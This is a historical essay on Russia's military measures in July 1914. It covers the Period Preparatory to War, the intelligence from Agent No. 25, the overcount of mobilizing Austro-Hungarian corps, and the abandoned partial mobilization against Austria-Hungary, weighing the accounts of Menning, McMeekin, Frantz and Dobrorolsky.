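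The order shows that Russia used both sets of measures, including the extraordinary ones, from the first day. The regulation had provided for an interval in which the Council could see how the negotiations went before spending more and doing more. The General Staff concluded from the order that everything in the regulation came into force on 26 July, but the evidence does not quite support this. The list attached to Martos's order contained only one extraordinary measure, the fetching of maps. Calling up extra reservists still needed an order from the war minister, and the pamphlet contains no such order.

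Rauchensteiner writes that Russia claimed technical reasons for applying the Period to the whole empire, but Martos wrote of European Russia, and a letter and a cipher telegram of 27 July confirm that it was in force in Livonia, on the Baltic coast. European Russia included the Warsaw and Vilna military districts, which bordered Germany and were both left out of the partial mobilization that Russia ordered on 29 July. Any precaution had to include Warsaw, which also bordered Austrian Galicia, but Vilna faced only Germany. Mines in the Baltic were likewise a measure against Germany, because Austria-Hungary had no coast there. The drafters of the regulation had foreseen that the war and navy ministers might choose a smaller area to suit the likely enemy, so by including these areas Russia was preparing from 26 July for a war with Germany too. This was prudent given Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary,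 but it makes the Period hard to describe as a measure against Austria-Hungary alone.

### What the army did by 29 July

The easiest measures went ahead everywhere. Troops in European Russia received orders to return from their summer camps to their garrisons. This moved many of them further from the frontier, but a regiment had to be in its garrison before its reservists could join it. Officers came back from leave, and the governor of Kovno, near the East Prussian border, declared a state of war in the town on 26 July.

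Captured messages also record the movement of cover troops. By noon on 27 July the 6th Hussar Regiment had reached Mława, close to the border with East Prussia, with a detachment of mounted engineers. The 4th Dragoons and the 4th Don Cossacks were in Grajewo and Szczuczyn by 28 July, but they had only returned to their garrisons. On 30 July a battalion of riflemen arrived in Kalisz and a Cossack regiment in Częstochowa, both near the German frontier. These units were far smaller than the army corps that a concentration would have sent forward.

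The army didn't always keep to the regulation. On 27 July some frontier guards left their posts and withdrew inland, which they were supposed to do only once Russia mobilized. By 29 July guards from several of these posts had been told to return, and the General Staff in Berlin later accepted that local commanders had acted hastily and against orders. More seriously, after Germany occupied Russian Poland, its officials concluded that from 26 July the Russian army had requisitioned horses everywhere, far beyond what the regulation allowed. On 26 July the Russian war minister had promised the German attaché that the army had not taken a single horse. If the German officials were right, he was either misleading the attaché or did not know what his own officers were doing.

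Preparations for the next stage were also under way within three days of the Period's start. On the evening of 28 July, Menning writes, the chief of the General Staff sent out a warning order that named 30 July as the first day of a general mobilization, which the emperor had not yet approved.

### Was it mobilization?

Menning tests for a mass call-up, the assembly of troops, and large movements towards the frontier. Gunther Frantz and the American historian Sidney Fay argued the other side in the 1920s, as Sean McMeekin has more recently, and their case relies heavily on reservists and cover troops. The regulation allowed for both, so the question is how far the army went.

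Some reservists did report early. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* relies here on Russian prisoners of war, who described "control mobilizations" shortly before the war. In these exercises, held under rules dating from 1911, the army called up an area's actual reservists, along with horses and carts, to bring a unit to full war strength. According to the prisoners, the 260th Infantry Regiment had such an exercise on 4 July and the 221st on 27 July. The 280th Regiment was complete by 28 July and travelled that day from Kiev to Kholm, opposite Galicia. German officials also received reports of reservists joining individual units in Moscow, Odessa and the fortress of Ossowiec.

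The German General Staff thought this was the visible part of a hidden mobilization. But the 4 July exercise took place almost three weeks before the ultimatum to Serbia, so it cannot have been a response to it, and three regiments are very few in an army the size of Russia's. The General Staff's own reports contain the best evidence against a mass call-up. On 29 July Russian reservists were still working in the mines of German Silesia. German officers had still found no general call-up by late evening on 30 July, when they learned that all classes of reservists had reported in Moscow that morning. The partial mobilization explains why they reported.

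The prisoners' statements about troop movements support the same conclusion. The General Staff could use them to count how many units had left their garrisons for the frontier each day.

| Date of departure | Units |
|---|---|
| 23 to 25 July | 4 |
| 26 to 29 July | 15 |
| 30 July | 18 |
| 31 July | 35 |

The count is incomplete because it includes only units from which the Germans had taken prisoners, and the General Staff admitted that it could not tell whether the units were mobilized when they left. Three units left on 23 and 24 July, before any order for the Period, so some of these journeys were probably routine and some of the prisoners may have misremembered the date. Even so, the count shows that departures rose slightly when the Period began and sharply with the mobilization orders.

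Russia was therefore not mobilizing under another name before 29 July, if mobilization means bringing an army up to war strength. The General Staff claimed that by then the active army lacked only some men and part of its horses, but men were the main thing a mobilization supplied. Menning's conclusion is more convincing than his description of the Period as an improvement in readiness, which he illustrates with returning officers and guarded bridges. The army was working through the preliminary steps of a mobilization in the districts facing Germany as well as those facing Austria-Hungary. It had also posted the cover troops an army needs before it can mobilize safely. McMeekin's side is right about where these measures were leading, and a German officer could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion.

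Nobody has established how much time these preparations saved. Even the German General Staff gave no figure, though it had every reason to. The saving could not have exceeded five days, because the Period ran from 26 to 30 July and general mobilization began on 31 July. It was probably well below that, because the slowest jobs, gathering reservists from across the empire and moving the corps by rail, had hardly begun. Even two or three days would have mattered to Berlin, though, because the Russian staff allowed 13 to 15 days for mobilization.

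### The paper of November 1912

The strongest documentary evidence of bad faith is the record of a meeting on 21 November 1912 (8 November in the Julian calendar), which recommends lulling the enemy with negotiations. Four generals met to discuss supply and other rear services for a war against Austria-Hungary. One of them, Mikhail Alekseev, had argued that Russia's main attack should be on Austria-Hungary. The generals expected Austria-Hungary to cause a war by trying to deprive Serbia of its gains against the Turks. They wanted Russia to announce its mobilization without delay and enter the war while the Austrians were still busy with the Serbs.

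An existing order treated the announcement of mobilization as a declaration of war. The generals wanted to cancel it because it could cause serious misunderstandings with powers that Russia did not intend to fight, at least at first. They also thought it might be useful to finish concentrating the troops without opening hostilities, so that the enemy would keep hoping for peace. They wanted Russia to hide its measures behind negotiations, which would calm the enemy's fears and, if possible, gain a few days. Russia was not to start fighting unless the enemy committed an obvious act of aggression.

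The German editors made the generals' recommendation sound worse than it was by translating it as "sham negotiations". The adjective in the original Russian, which a footnote gives, is *iskusnymi*, meaning "skilful". Even the literal wording shows that the generals saw diplomacy as a way to cover a military build-up.

The paper is a list of proposals, and the pamphlet includes nothing to show that the war minister or the emperor adopted them. No diplomat signed the paper, and it deals with the days after a mobilization, whereas the Period came before one. One proposal resembles Russian policy in 1914, when ministers insisted they could mobilize without going to war, but a government that wanted to keep the peace while protecting itself would have said the same.

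The generals' other advice poorly matches what Russia did in July 1914. They wanted an immediate mobilization, timed to match the enemy's. Nicholas II waited five days after his ministers first discussed mobilizing, and then at first ordered only a partial mobilization. If the purpose of the negotiations was to win time for the army, he wasted much of it. The paper is evidence of how some Russian generals thought about diplomacy in 1912. To use it against Sazonov in 1914, a historian would need to show that Sazonov knew of it or followed its advice, and neither the General Staff nor Dobrorolsky's article does that.

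### What the secrecy proves

Secrecy was part of the regulation from the beginning. Ministers had to send their orders in cipher, and the cover troops were to take up positions under the pretext of manoeuvres. The corps headquarters that asked for calm on 26 July was applying a rule from 1913. Because Sazonov and the generals did not devise the concealment for the July 1914 crisis, it can't show what they expected Germany to do that week.

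Trachtenberg infers from Russia's secrecy that the Russians knew the risk, and he extends this inference to the French in the forum that Jervis and colleagues published. The inference does not depend on when Russia chose to be secretive. The natural reply is that publicity would have been more dangerous. If Russia had announced that it was sending cover troops to the East Prussian border, the German generals would have had a public reason to demand the same, and Austria-Hungary could have said that Russia was threatening it. Preparing quietly left the diplomats more room to negotiate.

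This is a reasonable defence of Russian motives, but it implies that Trachtenberg's main point is correct, because a government that hides its measures to avoid provoking its neighbour knows that they are provocative. The remaining disagreement is over whether the Russians were reckless. They may have expected Germany to learn of the preparations late, or to see that the preparations stopped short of mobilization, and judged the risk of provoking Germany to be smaller than the danger of being caught unready.

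Both calculations were doubtful. Recalling officers, sealing parts of the frontier and sending cavalry into border towns are hard to conceal from people living on the other side. And if German officers noticed troops moving into covering positions and heard the cover story that it was an exercise, they would be less likely to believe the Russians when they said, truthfully, that they had not ordered mobilization.

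## How Russia read Austria-Hungary's preparations in 1912 and 1914

Russian officers relied on what they had learned from the crisis over Galicia in the winter of 1912–13 to interpret Austria-Hungary's military preparations in July 1914. They concluded that thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps were mobilizing, when the real number was eight.

### Agent No. 25

In October 1912 Serbia and its Balkan allies went to war with the Ottoman Empire and quickly took most of its European territory. Austria-Hungary wanted to limit Serbia's gains. Over the following weeks it strengthened its army in the south, near Serbia, and also in Galicia, where three corps (I, X and XI) faced Russia. A corps had more than 30,000 men.

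The General Staff learned much of this from a spy it called Agent No. 25, who had already supplied page-by-page photographs of deployment plans and other secret documents, some dating from 1908. In November 1912 Sukhomlinov told his fellow ministers that these earlier reports made the agent highly credible.

He is usually identified as Colonel Alfred Redl. According to 1914-1918-online, Redl had studied Russian in Kazan, and in 1907 he took over the espionage and counter-espionage department of Austro-Hungarian military intelligence. In 1912 he became chief of staff of VIII Corps in Prague, and he died the next year after his own side exposed him. Menning thinks the identification is reasonably probable but says that no one will ever be certain. Three of the five messages Menning prints came from Vienna, which fits slightly poorly with Redl's post in Prague, though a senior staff officer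 would have had reasons to visit the capital.

Those five messages date from late October to early December 1912 and described what the army was doing at the time. The first reported that the war ministry was bringing battalions in Bosnia up to at least 800 men by taking soldiers from their parent regiments, without calling up reservists. On 17 November the agent wrote that the ministry was preparing to call up reservists at 24 hours' notice and was adding a battery to every field artillery regiment. By 26 November he had telegraphed that the three Galician corps were mobilizing. Another telegram listed seven corps, the three in Galicia and four in the south. All seven were to reach wartime numbers but had not mobilized their supply columns and other rear services.

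Reports from other agents helped explain the missing services. Corps in the interior of Austria-Hungary were sending separate battalions and cavalry squadrons to Galicia, which raised the three corps there to the strength of five. In his last letter, which arrived by 9 December, Agent No. 25 added that freight trains were leaving for Galicia every day and that the Vienna arsenal was sending 89 guns to five towns there. The guns were for fortifications, which an army would strengthen either if it expected an attack or if it wanted a secure base for launching one.

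### The threat to the Russian deployment

The reinforcements numbered only 75,000 to 85,000 men, but they threatened the part of the frontier that Russia's war plan depended on most. Russian Poland jutted west between German East Prussia and Austrian Galicia, and Sukhomlinov's reforms had left few troops to hold it. One cavalry division and two under-strength rifle brigades covered the long stretch from Częstochowa to Lublin. To the east, two under-strength corps guarded the railway from Lublin through Kholm to Kovel, and two more were stationed near Rovno and Proskurov in the Kiev district.

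Russia planned to use that railway under Schedule 19A, its deployment plan for a war in which Germany attacked France first. Corps from the distant Moscow and Kazan districts would travel there and join the two already in place to form the Fourth and Fifth Armies. These armies would attack the Austro-Hungarians in Galicia from the west while the Third Army advanced from the Kiev district. But Austria-Hungary's reinforcements could reach the area one to two weeks sooner than Russia's. If the Austro-Hungarian troops in Galicia crossed the border and took the railway early, the Russian corps would have nowhere safe to assemble.

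General Kliuev, chief of staff of the Warsaw district, concluded that Russia could not count on assembling the two armies there while the Austrian army was on the frontier. The alternative was to form up further back, behind the River Sluch in the Kiev district and along the Western Bug in the Warsaw district. That meant abandoning ten Polish provinces. It would also expose any Russian force advancing into East Prussia to attack from behind, so Russia could not keep its promise to help France by attacking Germany on the sixteenth day of mobilization. A modest Austrian build-up in Galicia could therefore upset Russian plans against Germany as well as Austria-Hungary.

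### Why Nicholas II could wait in 1912

Nicholas II had already extended the service of the senior conscripts in early November, though the four frontier corps were still much smaller than the Austro-Hungarian force opposite them. Menning presents the extension as a remedy for Russian weakness. But it came before the agent's first report of mobilization in Galicia, so officers in Vienna may have seen it as a threat and reinforced partly in response.

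On 24 December he extended the conscripts' service again and moved some cavalry forward in the two frontier districts, but otherwise he waited. If Austria-Hungary attacked, he would accept the withdrawal into the interior and the harm it would cause.

He had some reason to think an attack was unlikely. In his letter of 17 November, Agent No. 25 had described an army eager for war and a foreign ministry from which no one could get a decision. The chief of the Austro-Hungarian General Staff, Blasius Schemua, was passive and without influence. The letter reached St Petersburg on 28 November, and the Russian General Staff included it in a report to the emperor two days later. The Russian military attaché in Vienna independently reported the same divisions. In his last letter, the agent also told the Russians to wait until 15 December, when Austria-Hungary's preparations would be complete, and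 then wrote the single word "Ultimatum". The Russian General Staff took him to mean an ultimatum to Serbia, but the date passed without one.

A missed date was weak evidence on its own, because Austria-Hungary could have sent the ultimatum a week later. The reports of indecision in Vienna were more valuable, because the Russians could not tell from troop movements alone whether anyone had decided to use the troops. In 1912 they had a source who could tell them something about that. Menning also allows that the prospect of a settlement in London, where diplomats were negotiating over the Balkans, helped end the crisis. The worst was over by the end of December, although the tension lasted until early March 1913.

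### What the General Staff concluded

After the crisis, Russian intelligence officers reviewed their sources and concluded that Austria-Hungary could mobilize flexibly. It had separate plans for war with Russia, Serbia and Italy, but it could vary them and build up against Russia faster than expected. The officers also concluded that the three corps in Galicia would mobilize secretly, either before Austria-Hungary declared a state of alarm or as soon as it did. An Austro-Hungarian mobilization manual in Russian hands, probably supplied by Agent No. 25, seemed to support this. From then on, Russian officers were to include those three corps in any count of mobilized corps, whether or not Vienna had announced their mobilization.

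The third conclusion, which Agent No. 25 reported in early 1913, was that Austria-Hungary would need at most seven corps to defeat Serbia. Russian staff officers estimated three corps in 1911 and six in March 1914. More than seven would therefore be a warning that Austria-Hungary was preparing for something larger.

Menning calls these assumptions reasonable, and each is on its own, but the second and third could together produce a false alarm. If Austria-Hungary sent the expected six corps against Serbia and did nothing in Galicia, a Russian officer following the rules would still add three, for a total of nine. The warning threshold was seven, so even a war confined to Serbia would exceed it. A lack of visible activity in Galicia would not reassure anyone, because the staff expected mobilization there to be secret.

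Russia had meanwhile done little about its own weakness. In 1913 it adopted a large programme to strengthen the army, and in September it split the Third Army to create an Eighth. But it made no basic change to the mobilization schedule or the thin peacetime deployment, so the railway through Kholm was nearly as exposed in July 1914 as it had been in 1912.

### Counting to thirteen

On 27 July 1914 the General Staff understood that Austria-Hungary was mobilizing six full corps and parts of two others against Serbia. It also learned that VIII and IX Corps, in Bohemia, were distributing call-up notices. Sukhomlinov sent the day's intelligence estimate to the emperor and the foreign ministry, with an addendum on what Vienna's announcement implied. According to the addendum, Austro-Hungarian units could mobilize before any declaration, and the frontier corps would do so "without any doubt as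 the experience of the 1912 conflict indicates". The staff treated this as certain on the basis of one earlier case, although the manual had established only that it was possible.

News that Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia arrived in the middle of the next afternoon. Menning writes that further intelligence that day confirmed mobilization in VIII and IX Corps and in the three Galician corps. This brought the total to thirteen corps, more than three-quarters of the Austro-Hungarian army. General Nikolai Monkevits, who had previously headed the staff's intelligence office, cited the late Agent No. 25's opinion that a war against Serbia required no more than seven. The obvious inference was that the other six were intended for use against Russia.

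That evening Yanushkevich issued a warning order for a general mobilization to begin on 30 July. Menning finds the order unsurprising given the count. The timing supports him, but the declaration of war had arrived only hours earlier, and the ministers had approved a partial mobilization in principle on 25 July, before the staff had counted anything. Yanushkevich might have issued the same order even if he had believed that only eight corps were mobilizing. The count probably made him more confident in it.

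### What Austria-Hungary had mobilized

Franz Joseph, the Austro-Hungarian emperor, ordered mobilization against Serbia on Sunday, 26 July. The alert went out the next day because some country post offices had no staff on Sunday. According to *The First World War*, seven corps mobilized for the campaign, with 20 infantry divisions and three cavalry divisions. The army also mobilized III Corps, from Graz, which added three infantry divisions and brought the total to eight of the army's sixteen corps.

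Menning does not itemize the Russian staff's total of thirteen corps. The sum works if the staff added VIII and IX Corps and the three corps in Galicia to the eight full and partial corps it already knew about.

| Part of the Russian count | Corps | What Austria-Hungary was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Six full corps and parts of two others | 8 | Mobilizing eight corps, for Serbia and as a reserve |
| VIII and IX Corps, in Bohemia | 2 | Mobilizing both, but as part of the same eight |
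| I, X and XI Corps, in Galicia | 3 | Not yet mobilizing |
| Total | 13 | 8 |

On this reconstruction, the unadjusted count of 27 July was exactly right. The staff then either counted the two Bohemian corps twice or had already mistaken other corps for them. It added the remaining three corps because of the lesson of 1912.

In Galicia that lesson was wrong because Austria-Hungary had drawn a different one from 1912. Conrad von Hötzendorf, again chief of its General Staff, remembered how bitterly the army had resented mobilizing that year and then not fighting. According to *The First World War*, he apparently refused to begin a preparatory mobilization and said that he could order one now only if war was certain. On 23 July, a few hours before the ultimatum, the army told the corps meant for Serbia, but not those in Galicia, to stop exercises and return to their garrisons by the evening of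 25 July. Lesser precautions in Galicia may have gone unrecorded and could explain the reports that reached St Petersburg on 28 July, but the forces intended for Russia had not been ordered to mobilize.

Those forces, which the Austro-Hungarian staff called the A Echelon, mobilized only after Russia did. Conrad asked for general mobilization on 30 July, when news of Russian mobilization was arriving. *The First World War* gives 4 August as the earliest possible first day of mobilization for the A Echelon, four days after Russia's. Large formations would be ready only between the fifteenth and eighteenth days, or 18 to 21 August. Russia therefore had more time than its staff believed to protect the railway through Kholm.

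The eighth corps also shows that a threshold of seven was a poor way to tell a local war from a general one. Conrad mobilized III Corps partly because he feared that Czech troops might mutiny and partly because he distrusted Italy, whose pro-Austrian chief of staff had just died. Neither reason involved attacking Russia, but the extra corps took even a correct count past the number that was supposed to alarm the Russians.

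The Russian staff's belief in Austro-Hungarian flexibility was partly justified. Four of the eight corps belonged to the B Echelon, an army that Conrad could send either to Serbia or to Galicia. The high command impressed on its commander, General Böhm-Ermolli, that he would have to move north at once if war with Russia broke out, so an observer in St Petersburg had good reason to see those four corps as a possible threat. Conrad also believed the army could be redirected. He assured Franz Joseph of this in April 1914, against the objections of his railway officers, but when he tried it in August the plans fell into disorder.

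Austro-Hungarian intelligence officers were drawing similar conclusions about Russia. In the spring of 1914 they took a Russian test mobilization as preparation for war, and Rauchensteiner thinks they were correct. But Russia had been holding such exercises under rules dating from 1911, so this one was poor evidence that Russia expected a war that year.

When Sazonov defended Russian policy to the German ambassador on 29 July, he complained that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, about half its army, as *The First World War* records, rather than the inflated thirteen. Eight was correct and matched the unadjusted estimate his ministry had received two days earlier. He may not have known about the higher figure, may have doubted it, or may have wanted to conceal how much Russian intelligence claimed to know. If he believed the lower figure, he and the General Staff were pressing for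 mobilization based on different estimates of Austria-Hungary's forces. Even thirteen corps were an argument only for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, but Yanushkevich's warning order prepared the army to mobilize against Germany as well.

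## The attempt to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone

On 28 July, Yanushkevich warned the army to expect a general mobilization while Russia's diplomats told other governments to expect a partial one. Sazonov wanted to show Austria-Hungary that it could not crush Serbia without facing Russia, and to show Germany that Russia was not preparing to attack it. The partial order went out around midnight on 29 July. About eighteen hours later, Russia replaced it with a general mobilization.

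### What the order covered

The idea dated from the Council of Ministers on 24 July. The ministers' resolution included an appeal for more time, advice to Serbia, and then a request for the Tsar's permission to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts and the Black Sea Fleet. Andrey Pavlov, a historian at St Petersburg State University, describes mobilization as the resolution's last resort. He thinks the ministers left out Warsaw and Vilna because they hoped to limit the war to the Balkans, a hope he calls illusory.

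The Tsar agreed and added the Baltic Fleet. This weakened the message, because the obvious enemy in the Baltic was Germany.

The order applied to the thirteen corps that Russia meant to use against Austria-Hungary. The Russian staff believed Austria-Hungary was also mobilizing thirteen corps, but the match was a coincidence. At war strength, with more than 30,000 men each, the Russian corps would total at least 400,000 men, not counting supply services and the battalions that trained replacements. The table lists each district's role in Schedule 19A, the deployment plan in force.

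| District | Position | Role under Schedule 19A | Partial mobilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiev | Opposite eastern Galicia | Base of the Third and Eighth Armies, against Austria-Hungary | Included |
| Odessa | Black Sea coast and Romanian border | Cover for the south | Included |
| Moscow and Kazan | Interior | Source of corps for the armies assembling in the Warsaw district | Included |
| Warsaw | Between East Prussia and Galicia | Assembly area of the Fourth and Fifth Armies, against Austria-Hungary, and the Second, against Germany | Left out |
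| Vilna | Opposite East Prussia | Base of the First Army, against Germany | Left out |

Russia had therefore left out the district where two of its four armies against Austria-Hungary were supposed to form.

### Sazonov's reasons

Sazonov had argued on 24 July that Russia could not back down again, but he did not want a war with Germany. Mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary seemed to let Russia act without giving Germany cause to respond, and Jagow had indicated that Germany could tolerate a mobilization confined to the south. Dobrorolsky considered Sazonov an optimist and blamed this optimism for the minister's repeated efforts to persuade the Tsar that a partial mobilization would do good.

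McMeekin is harsher, calling the partial mobilization a diplomatic trick meant to show France and especially Britain that Russia was giving Germany no pretext for war. According to a review in Berfrois, an online magazine, he concludes that Sazonov knew the plan was unworkable. McMeekin has some evidence that the problem was no secret, since Vladimir Kokovtsov, then prime minister, had pointed it out in November 1912. But he relies heavily on Dobrorolsky, who describes Sazonov as believing in the measure until 28 July. If Sazonov had wanted only to impress foreign governments, he would have had little reason to keep defending the plan to the Tsar in private.

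### Why the staff objected

On 24 July Yanushkevich told Dobrorolsky to bring him the material for a partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky answered that the General Staff had not prepared one. He described the exchange in a memoir first published in Russian in Belgrade in 1921, and Gunther Frantz summarized it for German readers in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. Frantz worked in the German state archives and wanted to show that Russia was responsible for the war, but he accepted Dobrorolsky's technical objections and added some that Dobrorolsky had left out.

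The Fourth Army shows the difficulty. Under Schedule 19A it would assemble around Lublin, in the Warsaw district, where one under-strength corps was already stationed. The other corps would come by rail from the Moscow and Kazan districts. In a partial mobilization, reservists in Moscow and Kazan would bring those corps up to strength as usual, but the staff would then have to decide where to send them, and each choice had a serious drawback.

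If the staff followed Schedule 19A, the trains would unload in a district that had not mobilized, with only weak peacetime units to protect the arriving troops. Russia would also be massing an army next to Germany, in a district it had left out to reassure Berlin. Sending the corps to the Kiev district instead would require new timetables and unloading points on railways that the Third and Eighth Armies also needed. It would also leave the whole northern border of Galicia open, as Dobrorolsky warned, so Austria-Hungary could move against Kiev with little fear of attack from that side. If the corps stayed in their garrisons, Austria-Hungary would face only the armies from the Kiev district.

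A later general mobilization would make matters worse. Corps already sent to Kiev would have to turn back towards Lublin, using trains that the staff had assigned to other troops. Reservists would also be in the wrong places. Frantz points out that Moscow and Kazan lay in the most heavily Russian part of the empire and supplied many of the reservists for units in other districts. A man living near Moscow might belong to a regiment near Warsaw. If the army called him up in a partial mobilization, his regiment would not be ready to receive him, while leaving him at home would mean a second call-up a few days later that needed the same railways again, and the units facing Germany would fill their ranks last.

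These difficulties mostly concerned concentration. The four districts could call up their men, but without Warsaw the staff had no prepared plan for moving all of them against Austria-Hungary.

### Why Yanushkevich first accepted the idea

Dobrorolsky's warning did not change Yanushkevich's mind at once. Frantz plausibly attributes this to political considerations. The ministers wanted a middle course between doing nothing and threatening Germany, and a partial mobilization looked like one. Yanushkevich had also been chief of the General Staff only since that spring. Someone who thought mainly about calling up reservists could easily have missed a problem that would arise only when the trains had to leave.

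According to Dobrorolsky, Yanushkevich soon saw the danger but could not persuade the Tsar. Schuker's complaint that officers failed to warn the ministers may therefore be only partly fair. Someone probably warned Nicholas II before 28 July, but Sazonov was still defending the partial plan, so either he had not heard the objection or he was not convinced by it.

### Technical necessity or staff preference

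The General Staff had a real problem, but it was partly the staff's own fault. Menning puts the lack of a workable partial mobilization first among Russia's deficiencies after the crisis of 1912. That crisis had been over a possible war with Austria-Hungary, so the need for a plan was obvious, yet the staff still had none twenty months later.

Dobrorolsky wrote that the staff hoped that by the end of 1914 each military district would be able to mobilize without relying on men from elsewhere. A new mobilization schedule was also in preparation, and officers had until mid-September to send in their corrections. The crisis therefore came while Russia was still using the system that made a partial mobilization most difficult.

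McMeekin uses Dobrorolsky's evidence to argue that a partial mobilization without Warsaw was technically impossible, but that evidence is more qualified. In a book published in Moscow in 1929, Dobrorolsky explained that the four districts could have mobilized without delay, but that disorder would come if a general mobilization had to follow. Konstantin Tarasov's *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as Provocation," 2023) draws attention to this later version. It fits Dobrorolsky's earlier account, which also warned of disaster if the whole army had to mobilize a few days later. He thought a general mobilization would be needed because he expected Germany to fight alongside Austria-Hungary. His conclusion that Russia should mobilize everything at once depended on this political forecast as well as on railway timetables.

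Tarasov also reinterprets Dobrorolsky's best-known sentence. The French and German translations, on which English-speaking historians relied, have him calling the war a "decided thing" after the ministers' first decisions, which sounds as if Russia's rulers had chosen war. The Russian wording is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to "the war was already a foregone conclusion", and in context it could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects hindsight, since Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one officer who had seen from the beginning that Russia could not avoid fighting Germany.

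Danilov, the quartermaster-general, had his own reason to dislike a partial mobilization. The strike at East Prussia that he favoured depended on the Warsaw and Vilna districts, and a partial mobilization left both unprepared. In his memoirs, which Pavlov quotes, he wrote that a clash between the European nations seemed unavoidable in the fairly near future. An officer who believed this would naturally resist a measure that made sense only if Germany stayed out.

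Local records cast some doubt on the claim that Russia had no plan at all for a partial mobilization. Rena Kovalenko's *Kyiv Military District in Mobilization Plans of the Russian Empire* (2019) examines the call-up papers of Kiev county, whose conscription board prepared separate tables for general and partial mobilization in June 1914. The general call-up would bring in 13,817 men, of whom 10,802 were reservists and the rest militia. The partial one would bring in 1,296 reservists and no militia.

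Both tables used the same routes and hours. Reservists from Demievka, just outside Kiev, would hear the news at 3 a.m. on the first day, have 24 hours to settle their affairs, and walk to the muster station by 6 a.m. on the second day. The general table left little spare time for men further out. Ninety-six carts would carry 287 men from Chernyakhov, some 40 miles away. They would spend a night on the road and arrive on the morning of the third day.

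The smaller number does not fit the July order well. Russia intended to bring the corps of the Kiev district to full war strength, which would surely have needed more than 12 per cent of the county's reservists. The board may have been preparing for a more limited call-up. The papers therefore show that officials had considered a partial mobilization and worked out the local arrangements, but not that a plan for the July mobilization existed.

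Kovalenko concludes that the authorities could not have carried out partial and general mobilization at the same time, because both depended on the same men and roads. Starting with partial mobilization would have gained nothing if Germany was a serious threat, but it would not necessarily have wrecked general mobilization. In her view, the real risk of disorder came from the Tsar's changes of mind. Her account of the July crisis contains errors, such as listing Warsaw instead of Kazan among the four districts, but they do not affect the county figures.

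The staff was right that it would have to improvise to move the army against Austria-Hungary alone, and that improvising would be dangerous if Germany joined in. But this did not settle whether Russia had to mobilize against Germany on 30 July, which depended on how likely a German attack was and how many days Russia could safely lose. Generals had no special authority on whether Germany would attack.

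### Two decrees, 28 to 29 July

Dobrorolsky remembered 25 to 27 July as days of torment for the optimists. When Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Sazonov gave up hope. He told Yanushkevich that a general war was now unavoidable and that the army must not put off mobilizing. That evening officials prepared two decrees for the Tsar to sign, one for general mobilization and one for partial.

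Sazonov's diplomats were announcing a partial mobilization on the day he decided it was not enough. McMeekin's charge of deception is stronger for that evening than for the days before it, although Sazonov may have been leaving the final choice to the Tsar.

The timing of Yanushkevich's warning order shows whether he acted before the Tsar had approved anything. Menning places it on the evening of 28 July. Frantz, who had a copy that had been sent to Warsaw but no hour of dispatch, dated it to 29 July and assumed that it followed the Tsar's signature. Menning's date, which puts the warning before the signature, is probably better because he worked from Russian archives.

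On the morning of 29 July Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky the general mobilization order, signed by the Tsar. The order also needed the signatures of three ministers, and collecting them took Dobrorolsky most of the day. Frantz names the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs. But Dobrorolsky described visiting Nikolai Maklakov, the interior minister, whom he found praying in his study, so the third signature may have been Maklakov's. The navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could hardly believe what he was reading and said the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany.

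At about 9.30 p.m. Dobrorolsky was at the telegraph office, where the operators were ready to send the general mobilization order across the empire, when Yanushkevich telephoned and told him to stop. The Tsar had received a telegram from the Kaiser that offered German mediation and asked him not to hurry his military preparations. The Tsar now wanted the partial mobilization instead. Dobrorolsky went back to Yanushkevich's office, openly dismayed. Yanushkevich passed on the Tsar's answer to his generals, which was that they had done all they could to obtain a general mobilization and that he took full responsibility for refusing it.

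The partial order went out around midnight. In Kiev, the county police soon asked for five two-horse carts, "without losing a minute", to carry sealed packets to the villages. The conscription board summoned one of its members to the Polytechnic Institute at 8 a.m. on 31 July to help examine reservists. Neither message specified which kind of mobilization had begun, and villagers had little need to know because they would report at the same hours and by the same roads in either case.

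### The general order of 30 July

On 30 July, after military arguments had failed to persuade the Tsar, Yanushkevich asked Sazonov to present the political ones. According to Dobrorolsky, the danger was that the Kaiser would use the delay to extract a promise of neutrality from France, then declare war while Russia was only halfway through its partial mobilization and unready to fight.

The fear about France was far-fetched. President Poincaré had left St Petersburg only a week earlier, after a visit meant to show that the alliance was unbreakable. The second half of the argument was stronger, because it rested on the disorder the staff expected if Russia had to switch from partial to general mobilization.

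Staff officers were also explaining the objection to others. *Russian mobilization* reproduces a conversation, probably from the memoirs of the French ambassador, Maurice Paléologue, in which the startled narrator asks whether Russia could limit itself to a partial mobilization for the time being. His informant replies that the highest military officers have just examined the idea, and that it would mean "dislocating the entire machinery of general mobilization". If Germany then came to Austria-Hungary's aid, he says, Russia could not defend Poland or its border with East Prussia. The exchange gives a fair picture of the staff's case, although the informant was repeating a military conclusion he had not tested.

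Tsar Nicholas II received Sazonov at 2 p.m. He resisted at first because he did not want the moral responsibility for sending thousands of men to their deaths. Sazonov answered that Russia had to meet the war fully armed and on the best terms it could get. According to Pavlov, the generals thought Russia would inevitably face both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and that the Kaiser's friendly telegrams were meant only to gain time for an attack on France. The Tsar gave way and, according to Kovalenko, signed at 4 p.m.

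Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich, told him to issue his orders and advised him to "disappear for the whole day". Presumably he wanted to prevent the Tsar from cancelling the order a second time. Dobrorolsky put this call at about 1 p.m., which must be too early if the audience began an hour later. The telegrams left St Petersburg a few minutes after 6 p.m., and 31 July became the first day of general mobilization.

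Later critics accused Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich of deceiving the Tsar by letting the general mobilization continue on 29 July. Dobrorolsky denied this, and the midnight order supports him on the main point. But the warning telegram had already caused some harm. At Grodno, outside the four districts and not far from East Prussia, General Scheidemann began mobilizing his II Corps on 30 July. Frantz thinks Scheidemann probably acted too soon and on his own initiative, and admits he cannot show that St Petersburg wanted the corps mobilized. To a German observer, a corps mobilizing near the border would have looked like preparation for war with Germany, whatever the reason.

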